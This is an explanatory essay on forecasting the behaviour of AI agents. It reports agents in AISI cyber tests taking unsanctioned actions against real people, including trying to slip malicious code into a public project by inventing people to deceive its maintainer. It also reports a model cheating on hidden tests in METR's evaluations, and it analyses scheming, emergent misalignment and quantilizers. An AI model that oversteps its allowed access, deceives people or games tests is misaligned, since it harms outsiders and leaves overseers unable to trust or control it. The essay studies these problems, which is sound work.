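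METR's experience also shows why a forecast of the result has to define success. Predicting that a model will pass the hidden tests sounds the same as predicting that it will write the requested program, but if the model cheats to pass the tests, only the first prediction is correct.

### The AI Security Institute's 19 unsanctioned actions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar but higher-stakes surprise. In July 2026 it tested seven models on a cyber security challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents directed at real people and organisations on the internet, across 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting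 real-world harm.

The test conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended limits.

Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. These figures are poor estimates of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

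AISI could foresee what the agents would aim for, because it had set the challenge. It had given them internet access so they could download tools, and didn't anticipate that they would use it to target real people. It writes that it also didn't expect the behaviour to be so extensive or severe.

Someone else might have predicted the kind of means. Omohundro had listed manipulation among the ways to get resources when he restated his argument in 2013, and the experiment with blocked routes had appeared two months before the incident. A forecaster who had read both could have expected more rule-breaking in runs where the challenge seemed impossible. But neither source gives a probability for the behaviour in AISI's test, and some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended.

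AISI attributes the incident to the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, access to the open internet and the lack of instructions against such behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but AISI gave it after the incident and hadn't varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. OpenAI and Anthropic reported other incidents during tests that summer, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Anyone forecasting what agents will do in the next test can use these incidents as evidence, which AISI couldn't do when it designed this one.

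### Present agents are less consistent than ideal planners

The ideal agent of decision theory chooses the same action whenever it faces the same decision, unless two actions are equally good. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two runs of the same task can end very differently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of the error that models make is consistent and how much is random. They split it as follows:

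error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much the answers vary around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose three systems each make four estimates of how many vans a firm will need tomorrow, and the correct answer is 10.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
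|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 8, 16, 8, 16 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

The first two systems have the same total error, but after a few trials we can predict the first system's next mistake exactly. For the second, we can predict the size of the mistake but not its direction.

The researchers tested models from 2025 on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the random share of their errors. Long tasks also tend to be hard, so the researchers compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with more reasoning or actions than the task's median were about as successful as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

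Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the right target than at pursuing it consistently.

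One reason to expect more randomness on long tasks is that mistakes accumulate unless something corrects them. If an agent has a 1% chance of a slip at each step, the chance of at least one slip is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. Anyone who knows the rate can predict that a long task will probably include a slip, but not where it will happen or what will follow. Averaging many attempts reduces the variance, but it can't change an action the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

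Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance, and it counts any rare behaviour as mostly random, however purposeful the behaviour is when it happens. Suppose we score an attempt 1 if the agent breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, and it breaks the rule in a fraction *p* of attempts. The total error is then *p*, bias² is *p*² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, which gives an error-incoherence of 79%, although AISI describes agents that pursued their goal persistently.

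This doesn't account for the result about length, because longer and shorter attempts succeeded at similar rates. But it does mean inconsistency between runs is weak evidence about what an agent is doing within a run. The researchers also believe the objectives in their tasks matched what people wanted. They worry that when the training objective is wrong, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. Cheating on tests might be an example.

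### How well people predict models

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) paid people to predict the choices an AI system made on a person's behalf in problems involving risk, patience, sharing money and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was substantially closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. People's predictions also varied in line with their own choices. They seem to have asked what they would do in the AI's place, which works only as far as the system resembles them.

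People can predict broad traits better than this, but they tend to be optimistic. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. Their predictions correlated positively with measurements from inside the model for all the traits the researchers could analyse. But they tended to overestimate desirable traits, and they underestimated how readily the chatbot would flatter its user.

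*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a test in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations made them much more confident but hardly more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. They were right 61.4% of the time without the explanations and 63.4% with them, and with about 700 questions in all, that difference could easily be chance.

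Models may not know much about their own particular behaviour either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did. A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour with a score of +0.24. Its answers to the same questions about capable AI agents in general predicted its behaviour just as well (+0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (+0.35). A forecaster who asks a model what it will do therefore mostly gets a general theory of how AI systems behave.

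*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites earlier work in which human predictions of AI systems' performance became less reliable as the systems became more capable. Vingean uncertainty would lead us to expect success to become easier to forecast as systems improve. The two are compatible because forecasting success requires knowing how skilled the system is in the relevant domain. A language model works in thousands of domains, and its success on a hard task doesn't guarantee success on one that people find easy.

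### A survey taken before the results came out

In 2025 Owain Evans and his colleagues reported a result they called *emergent misalignment*. After they trained GPT-4o further on examples of insecure code, the model behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by giving dangerous advice to a bored user.

Before publishing, the team tested whether other researchers could have predicted this. They mixed the real results into a long list of plausible ones and asked researchers to rate how surprising each would be, Evans explains in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). The researchers found the real results highly surprising. They didn't expect the outcome even when they read a description of it, so they hadn't merely failed to imagine it.

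After the announcement, some people claimed that they had expected the result. One argued that training a model to undermine human interests in one area would straightforwardly make it do so in others. *On Emergent Misalignment* compares such claims with the survey and concludes that most of these people were misreporting what they had believed. They may not have taken part in the survey, so it can't show what any one of them had thought. Evans also called it "a little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, and it collected ratings of surprise, which are less exact than probabilities. It is still much better evidence than people's memories of what they expected. In the same interview, Evans said he knew of no theory that had predicted the result.

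Later work has made it less clear what a good forecast should have been. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to small properties of the training data. A difference in length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways, and the rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the test questions. A forecast of "some misalignment" would therefore be too vague to help a developer decide what to guard against.

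*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to turn such explanations into predictions from the training data. A judge rates, among other things, whether the examples teach a coherent bad character, whether the bad behaviour looks intentional or incompetent, and whether it reflects a broad attitude or a narrow slip. A developer can rate the data before training the model, so the model's later behaviour can show that a forecast was wrong.

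### Forecasting from small samples

Statistical forecasts can succeed without a theory of why a model acts as it does. A study listed by the research programme MATS forecast how models would behave in strategic situations after observing each model in five to ten other situations. The forecasts explained about half of the variation in behaviour on average, and up to 70% in the best case. Wiener described this kind of forecasting from past behaviour. It is easier with language models than it was for an admiral like Nelson, because a tester can put the same model through many situations in an afternoon.

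Rare behaviour is harder to forecast because a small test will usually miss it. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, a test of 122 runs has about a 1.2% chance of catching it, but a million runs in ordinary use would include about 100 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in the 168 runs, but if we treat those runs as independent, its true rate of taking shortcuts could still be as high as about 1.8%.

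Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from each test by estimating, for every request in a sample, the probability that the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour, even if it doesn't do so when they try it. One way is to read the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, which can reveal chances far too small to find by repeated trials.

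They then model how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. In their model, its negative logarithm shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The negative logarithm has halved from 8 to 4, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹, or one in ten, for 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

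In tests of whether people could misuse a model, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is imprecise, but a developer can still act on learning that a risk is nearer to one in a hundred than one in a million. Across their tests of the riskiest request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from average behaviour. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they would lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

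The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as those in the sample. Giving an agent access to the internet, or a task it believes is impossible, would break this assumption. The developer must also decide which behaviour to count. AISI could have used the method to estimate how often an agent would invent people to deceive a maintainer, but only if someone had thought of that first.

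## Is a plan that works likely to be dangerous?

The AI safety writer Rob Bensinger (2023) argues in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that most plans able to achieve a very hard technical goal would be deadly, whoever or whatever wrote them. His argument starts from the plan, whereas forecasters usually start from an agent and ask what it will do.

Bensinger's example of such a goal is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. Suppose someone picks a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve this goal. Bensinger thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Success would usually take knowledge and technology that could also do great damage. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats, which are convergent means.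 People's bodies and the food, water and sunlight they live on are resources, and people are a threat because they could build a rival AI.

Bensinger also claims that current machine learning is on track to produce systems that resemble random plans more than the plans of a civilization of human geniuses. His conclusion about AI needs both claims, because even if most possible plans are deadly, an AI system might draw its plans from a much safer set.

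### What success reveals about a plan

By Bayes' rule, the claim about random plans could be true even if few plans are drastic. Suppose that 1% of all plans that could be written would seize control of most of the world's resources. Suppose also that, for a very hard goal, these plans succeed one time in a thousand, while other plans succeed one time in ten million. Out of 100 billion random plans, a billion would seize control, and about a million of those would succeed. The other 99 billion would produce only about 9,900 successes, so about 99% of the successful plans would seize control.

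Suppose instead that the goal is to deliver one parcel to Leeds, and that plans that seize control succeed 50% of the time while other plans succeed 40% of the time. About 1.2% of the successful plans seize control, hardly more than the 1% we started with. Success is strong evidence of drastic means only if drastic plans succeed far more often than others. The likelihood ratio is 10,000 for the hard goal and 1.25 for the parcel, so Bensinger needs to restrict his claim to "superhumanly ambitious" goals.

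These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ratio for any hard goal. Controlling most of the world's resources also might not help much more than a large research budget would, because some hard goals may require a new idea rather than more resources. Sharadin similarly doubts that extreme wealth helps more than moderate wealth.

### Random by which weights?

Choosing a plan "at random" has no definite meaning until we give each plan a probability. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, drawn at random. The question is how likely the chord is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random direction and then a random distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's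 midpoint at random from the area of the circle. All three methods seem fair, so we can't answer the question without knowing which one is used.

We can't give all plans the same weight if they can be of any length, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. If we set a maximum length, equal weights are possible, but nearly all the plans will be close to that length, as with Arbital's set of programs. A typical successful plan would then contain some steps that work and a huge number of irrelevant ones, and how dangerous it is might depend mostly on the irrelevant steps.

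Bensinger instead weights plans by length, favouring shorter ones. In the standard version, we write plans in 0s and 1s and choose each digit by tossing a coin. A given plan of *n* digits then has probability 1/2^*n*, so a plan that is ten digits shorter is 1,024 times as probable. This weighting gets rid of most of the irrelevant steps, but it also favours plans that delegate the hard part. An instruction to build a machine that searches until it finds a complete design for brain emulation could be much shorter than the design itself, which would fill many books. If that machine chose its steps only for their chance of success, it would have reason to use convergent means. Weighting by length therefore gives Bensinger's claim some support, although nobody can list the successful plans to check.

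To forecast what a real planner will do, we need its *base distribution*, the probability that it produces each plan. The table compares the random draw with two imaginary planners that are much more competent.

| Source of plans | Plans that seize control | Success rate of those plans | Success rate of other plans | Share of successful plans that seize control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00001% | 99% |
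| Planner that almost never proposes it | 0.0001% | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Planner that sometimes proposes it | 5% | 10% | 1% | 34% |

A competent planner can often succeed without drastic steps, so we can infer less from its success about which steps it took. How likely a working plan is to be dangerous then depends heavily on how often the planner proposes seizing control. Bensinger recognizes that the impressive plans we know come from people, who largely share values and ways of thinking. He expects AI systems to draw their plans from different distributions.

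### Most possible bridges fall down

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "egregious misalignment" for an AI that strategically deceives its makers and resists correction. In an early version of *My research methodology* (2021), he called this an extreme and somewhat strange way for a system to fail. One commenter objected that such misalignment was the default result of optimizing for almost anything. Another replied that most possible bridge designs fall down, but you could reliably win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand.

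Suppose that only one in a billion possible arrangements of girders would stand, but that 9,999 out of every 10,000 bridges engineers finish do stand. Both can be true because engineers don't choose designs at random. An insurer pricing the next bridge needs the record of finished bridges and can ignore the one-in-a-billion figure. The commenter credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with making the same point about AI. Even if most possible designs would behave badly, it doesn't follow that anyone is likely to build one of them.

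Christiano also argued that what happens when a system optimizes for almost anything doesn't show what will happen when people try to build a useful AI. But he didn't think good intentions were enough to make an AI safe. He described an AI that searches for plans and predicts what cameras would record if it carried out each one, while people rate the predicted videos. Some plans could involve gathering resources unnoticed and then faking the camera images. A fake can look better than any real outcome, so the search might choose one of these plans even though people had rated every video. He guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of such a failure.

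One commenter replied that the bridge comparison depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that would stand, and that nobody can yet do this for advanced AI. Another asked whether bridges often fell down for thousands of years, before people had seen enough of them to develop exact models. The record of modern bridges depends on what builders learned from earlier collapses. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues more generally that people in most technical fields try a design, see what goes wrong and correct it, so the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones where this process breaks down.

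*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares advanced AI to a space probe. The engineers behind the Viking 1 Mars lander had a way to correct mistakes after launch, but they couldn't reach the lander to repair it in person. A mistake that damages the means of correction may be impossible to fix.

The commenter who proposed the comparison accepted that AI systems might fail suddenly, in ways people couldn't fix as they went along. That would be like finding a crack in one of the bridge's pillars, which is a reason to close that particular bridge. The fact that most bridge designs would fall down isn't a reason to close it, because that fact applies equally to safe bridges.

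So far, developers have been able to correct many failures of AI agents. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, for example, and AISI found its agents' unsanctioned actions before they had caused any real-world harm that it could identify. But nobody could learn from a plan that killed everyone, so the record of corrected failures is better evidence about plans whose early effects people can notice and survive than about plans that would kill everyone.

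### Does training pick solutions at random?

Bensinger's claim about machine learning resembles a *counting argument*, which infers that training will probably produce a certain kind of system because most possible systems are of that kind. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues against a version that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in his report *Scheming AIs*. This version is about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims while planning to gain power. On this argument, a system that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it behaves well only to get through training. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training should tend to produce one.

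Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets the training problems right could give any answers to the rest, and only about one such function in 10⁴³ also gets ten particular new problems right. Such networks learn to solve new problems, even though we would expect them to fail if we gave every function the same weight.

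A network can learn the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. These networks often had internal settings quite close to those of good networks. Ordinary training avoids the bad ones, so it favors some of the networks that fit the data over others.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the fault lies in the *principle of indifference*, by which we give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. As with the chord, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. We could even give any event a 50% chance by counting only two possibilities, that it happens or that it doesn't.

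However, the parody works only against arguments that give every possibility equal weight. Listing an arbitrary answer to every addition problem would take about 1.4 billion binary digits, while a program that adds can be very short. Giving shorter programs more weight would therefore strongly favour one that adds correctly. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one reader derived this kind of weighting from an idealized computer that is equally likely to read a 0 or a 1 at each step. The reply was that there is no reason to expect this reasoning to apply to neural networks, because training gradually adjusts millions or billions of numbers rather than generating a program from random digits.

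Carlsmith replied that he favoured a looser argument, which he admits is not very rigorous. Suppose a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know is that Bob ate at one of them, Carlsmith thinks we should guess that it was probably Chinese. Suppose we then learn that Bob spent another afternoon playing golf, even though the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Carlsmith doesn't think this should change our guess about the restaurant much. Similarly, learning that networks don't simply memorize answers may be little evidence about whether they scheme.

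If Bob were equally likely to choose any of the restaurants, the probability that he chose a Chinese one would be about 91%. But if we learned that he was 20 times as likely to choose any given Mexican restaurant as any given Chinese one, the probability that he chose a Mexican one would rise from 9% to about 67%. Carlsmith agrees that real evidence about what training selects for could outweigh the count in this way. He asks critics to name a property that training selects for and schemers lack.

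Belrose and Pope suggest a reason to doubt that training would produce a schemer. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith might answer that a schemer is still consistent in pursuing the same goal during training and afterwards. He does think that the extra reasoning scheming requires counts against it. The evidence about addition therefore shows that a counting argument alone can't support a confident prediction of scheming, but it doesn't justify confidence that scheming won't happen.

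Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a separate goal that training could fill in at random. They prefer to say that training produces patterns of behaviour, which people then describe in terms of goals. Belrose later explained that this was a backup argument, for readers who still wanted to apply the principle of indifference to goals. Carlsmith objected that goals sometimes explain behaviour. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there and has worked out that the flight will get him there. An agent that plans this way has a goal in a fairly strong sense, though it doesn't follow that training picked the goal at random.

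### Do models that learn from people plan like people?

Critics can also object to Bensinger's claim by pointing out that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Bensinger anticipated this objection, writing that a system doesn't need to be human to model humans, just as it doesn't need to be a cloud to model clouds. If a system became good enough at imitation to invent brain emulation, he would expect its internal workings to be alien rather than those of a human mind with some random errors.

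In the comments on Bensinger's post, a critic argued that language models and human brains learn from much the same data, with similar objectives, and so develop similar internal models. Someone replied that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would learn from the same data but wouldn't represent the world as a brain does. The critic accepted that two systems can have the same model of the world but different goals. But human writing also contains plans and judgements about what is good, and a model that learns to continue that writing may learn these too.

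Critics also point out that training favours simple solutions. This doesn't contradict Bensinger, who already gives shorter plans more weight, and a simple plan needn't be human or safe. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description, and we choose a language that gives short descriptions to likely solutions, then calling a solution simple only repeats that it is likely. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on an analogy to evolution, rather than a theory that data could refute, to support their claim that present training methods will produce alien minds.

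Developers train a model with rewards only after it has learned to predict human text. If the reward training only makes some of the model's existing solutions more frequent, its plans should stay fairly close to human ones.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after training by reward. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved as many problems or more when both were given many attempts. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 60% makes the model far more useful, but it may still be using a method it already had.

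Longer training can apparently go further and give a model new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model by reward for a long time on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed no matter how many attempts it made. These new abilities don't necessarily involve inhuman methods, since a person might solve the same problems in the same way.

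Training by reward can also make a model's reasoning look less human. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model by reward without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. When DeepSeek rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. Evidently, the reward for correct answers had not trained the first model to write as people do. But a plan written in mixed languages can still be quite ordinary.

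More recent results don't show a steady move towards the drastic plans Bensinger describes. In the 2026 tests by Alparslan and colleagues, the final reward-trained model gave fewer instrumental answers than the copy that had only learned to imitate examples. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often in METR's tests, much as a student might look for the answers to an exam. The agent that invented several people to deceive a software maintainer used a method that humans have long used. These cases count against the idea that training now draws plans from something like a random distribution. They are much less reassuring about safety, because human writing includes fraud, theft and war.

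They also concern tasks that people can already do, or at least check. Bensinger's claim is about goals beyond anything people have achieved, for which no human examples exist. The further a search goes past human examples, the less those examples may limit it. For instance, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, rediscovered some standard corner sequences and later abandoned them. There is no comparable test for an invention like brain emulation.

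### Choosing from the best plans at random

A planner's behaviour depends on how it chooses among its proposals as well as on where they come from. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for several plans for an operation. A second program estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The more plans the system considers, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a flaw in the estimates, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope think that it still wouldn't find plans to blackmail the hospital, because the estimating program didn't learn to rate such plans favourably.

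The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit this kind of failure in *Quantilizers* (2016). A *quantilizer* doesn't take the plan with the highest score. Instead, it chooses at random from the best fraction *q* of a base distribution. Suppose the delivery firm can generate plans like those its managers would propose. With *q* at 1%, the quantilizer works like this:

1. Generate 10,000 plans from the base distribution.
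2. Rank them by how much each is expected to shorten deliveries.
3. Keep the best 100.
4. Choose one of the 100 at random and carry it out.

Suppose one of the 10,000 plans has a hidden flaw that would cause a disaster. A manager who picked a plan at random would have a 0.01% chance of choosing it. In the worst case, the flaw also gives the plan a score in the top 100, and the quantilizer then has a 1% chance of choosing it. A system that always picked the highest-scoring plan might choose it every time.

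The general proof is short. Let *B*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* in the base distribution, and let *h*(*a*) be the harm it would do, which can't be negative. The expected harm of a plan drawn from the base distribution is

*c* = Σ *B*(*a*) × *h*(*a*).

The quantilizer discards every plan outside the best fraction *q*. The probabilities of the remaining plans add up to *q*, so it divides each of them by *q* to make the total 1. If a plan lies on the boundary, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability. No plan's probability can therefore exceed *B*(*a*)/*q*, and the expected harm is at most

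Σ (*B*(*a*)/*q*) × *h*(*a*) = *c*/*q*.

This bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful, or if the scores are wrong in the worst possible way. In return, the firm gives up some performance for any *q*. The table assumes that scores in the base distribution follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a plan drawn from that distribution has a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster.

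| Fraction *q* | Average score of the chosen plan | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (an ordinary draw) | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 100% |

Each time the firm makes *q* ten times smaller, the limit on the risk becomes ten times higher, but the score improves by less than it did the time before, so the firm would gain most from the first, fairly mild selection. Similarly, the hospital system's method of taking the best of *N* independent proposals can raise the chance of any given kind of plan by at most a factor of *N*.

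### What the bound leaves out

The guarantee is useful only if disastrous plans are rare in the base distribution. If a tenth of the original plans would cause a disaster, then with *q* at 1% the bound is above 100% and rules nothing out. A quantilizer that drew from Bensinger's random successful plans would still very probably choose a deadly one. People's own plans seem a better source, but a language model that imitates people has a slightly different distribution. If it proposes a disastrous plan 0.1% of the time when the firm believes the figure is 0.01%, the true limit is 10%, not 1%. The firm would have to estimate this rate from samples, which is hard for rare behaviour.

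The proof also assumes that a plan does the same harm whether it comes from a person or from the quantilizer. A manager negotiating with a carrier by telephone will notice if the carrier becomes angry, but a machine following the same plan may not. A plan's effects can also change when many firms use it. One firm that moves its stock to Leeds does no harm, but a thousand quantilizers that all favour Leeds could overload the roads. The bound applies to such cases only if the original expected harm is calculated with these effects included.

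The bound covers a single choice, so the risk adds up over many choices. The firm could instead apply the quantilizer once, to a plan for the whole year that includes responses to events. The bound would then cover the year, but the firm would need a base distribution of complete yearly plans and a way to score them.

The inequality also restricts good outcomes as much as bad ones, which is a problem for the hard goals Bensinger has in mind. If one plan in a billion from the base distribution would lead to brain emulation, a quantilizer with *q* at 1% has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of choosing such a plan. To have a good chance, it would need a *q* of around one in a billion, and the bound on harm would then be useless unless disastrous plans were much rarer still. A quantilizer can produce the better ideas of a firm's managers more reliably, but it can't safely produce an invention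 they would almost never have thought of.

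## Is a strange plan evidence of malice?

Suppose the delivery system proposes to send every Thursday's parcels for Bristol through a florist's cold store in Cardiff, and nobody at the firm can see why. One manager thinks it may be a clever saving, while another suspects the system is trying to harm the firm. *Malice* here means working against the people the system is meant to serve, rather than being indifferent to them, misunderstanding them or making a mistake. A plan can do great harm without malice, as in Bensinger's argument about very hard goals, so the second manager needs a reason to think the strangeness is evidence of malice in particular.

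### The equal-improbability argument

According to one argument, strangeness alone gives her almost no such reason. The argument combines familiar ideas about evidence, and the version below is a reconstruction rather than any one author's wording:

1. Almost any detailed plan is very improbable before one sees it.
2. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second.
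3. A malicious system also has a huge number of plans to choose from, so the florist plan is about as improbable with malice as without it.
4. Seeing the florist plan should therefore hardly change the probability of malice.

The first premise applies to ordinary plans as well as strange ones. If a plan consists of six choices, such as a town, a carrier and a day, and each choice has ten options, there are a million possible plans, with an average probability of one in a million.

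The second premise follows from Bayes' rule, which we can write in terms of odds:

odds of malice after seeing the plan = odds before × P(plan | malice) / P(plan | no malice).

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how many times as probable the plan is with malice as without it. Suppose the manager initially gave malice a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If the florist plan had one chance in a million with or without malice, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%. The same is true if the plan had one chance in a billion in both cases. A ratio of 2 would raise the probability to about 2%, and a ratio of 10 would raise it to about 9%. To reach 50%, the ratio would have to be 99.

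The third premise is the one to question. It's plausible when we know nothing about what a malicious system would want, much as Gallow's random agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. But it's false if the plan has some feature that suits a hostile purpose much better than an honest one.

### Why improbable events need not be suspicious

Any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of one in 1,048,576, so every set of 20 tosses produces an event this improbable. Most people would still suspect the coin after 20 heads in a row, but not after a jumbled sequence.

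The philosopher Paul Horwich explained the difference in *Probability and Evidence* (1982). On his account, an event is surprising if it was improbable given what we believed and seeing it makes us doubt those beliefs. This requires a rival hypothesis that isn't too far-fetched and makes the event much more probable. Suppose one coin in 10,000 has two heads. Such a coin always lands heads, so seeing 20 heads in a row raises the probability that the coin is two-headed from 0.01% to about 99%. No comparably plausible hypothesis makes the jumbled sequence much more probable.

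The manager could invent a malicious plot to explain the florist plan. Perhaps the system wants the parcels to pass through Cardiff on Thursdays so that an accomplice can open them. If so, the plan was nearly certain. But she could have invented an equally good plot for any of the million plans. If she divides her 1% for malice evenly among a million plots, this one starts with a probability of one in 100 million. Honest planning would produce the florist plan about one time in a million, so the plot ends up with a probability of only about 1%. She gave malice the same probability at the start, so the plot's fit with the plan is no reason to suspect malice more.

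In *Does Origins of Life Research Rest on a Mistake?* (2007), the philosopher Roger White argued that the fact that an event was unlikely to happen by chance isn't by itself a reason to expect some other explanation. Stones on a hillside that spell out a greeting are suspicious because someone would have a motive to arrange them that way. In the manager's case, an agent chose the plan whether it was honest or hostile, so she has to ask whether a hostile agent would have had more reason than an honest one to choose it.

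Dan Baras is more sceptical that some facts call for an explanation. In *Calling for Explanation* (2022), he argues that the phrase is a sometimes misleading figure of speech and doesn't name a basic property of facts. If he is right, the manager can't use "this plan calls for an explanation" as a premise. She can still look for one because she'd like to know whether the plan will work or because a mistake would be expensive.

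### Concealment and needless harm

Some features do make malice more likely. Suppose the system kept two sets of records so that the managers wouldn't learn where the parcels went. If malicious systems conceal something in 20% of cases and other systems do so in 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 40. The probability of malice rises from 1% to

(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.005),

or about 29%. That is a large change, but malice is still less likely than not.

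The 0.5% figure is an average over very different systems. Some may be gaming their stated objective, and a system that cheats on a test has its own reason to hide what it did. The table divides up the same 99%.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of concealment | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | 1% | 20% | 29% |
| Specification gaming | 4% | 11% | 63% |
| Anything else | 95% | 0.06% | 8% |

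Concealment greatly raises the probability of malice, but in this example it makes specification gaming the most likely explanation. An investigator who considered only malice and proper functioning would miss this.

Needless harm can help distinguish malice from indifference. A planner that optimizes only for delivery times may cause harm as a side effect, or because the harm speeds up deliveries, but it has no reason to give up speed to cause harm. If the system slowed its own vans to block a rival's depot, and gained nothing else, indifference would be a poor explanation. But the observer must be able to tell that the harm was needless. When a plan relies on facts unknown to the people judging it, as Thompson's evolved circuit did, a useful step can look pointless.

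These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. A developer could estimate how often ordinary systems hide things by checking many of them. But apart from systems that researchers have trained to behave badly, there is no collection of confirmed malicious systems from which to measure the 20%.

### A malicious planner may prefer ordinary plans

A system that wanted to harm the firm, and expected the managers to inspect its plans, would have a reason to avoid attracting attention. Malice could therefore make a plan look less strange, a possibility left out of the argument so far. An honest system that searches widely does not have this reason to avoid attention, and its unexpected choices may reflect skill, as unexpected moves often do in chess.

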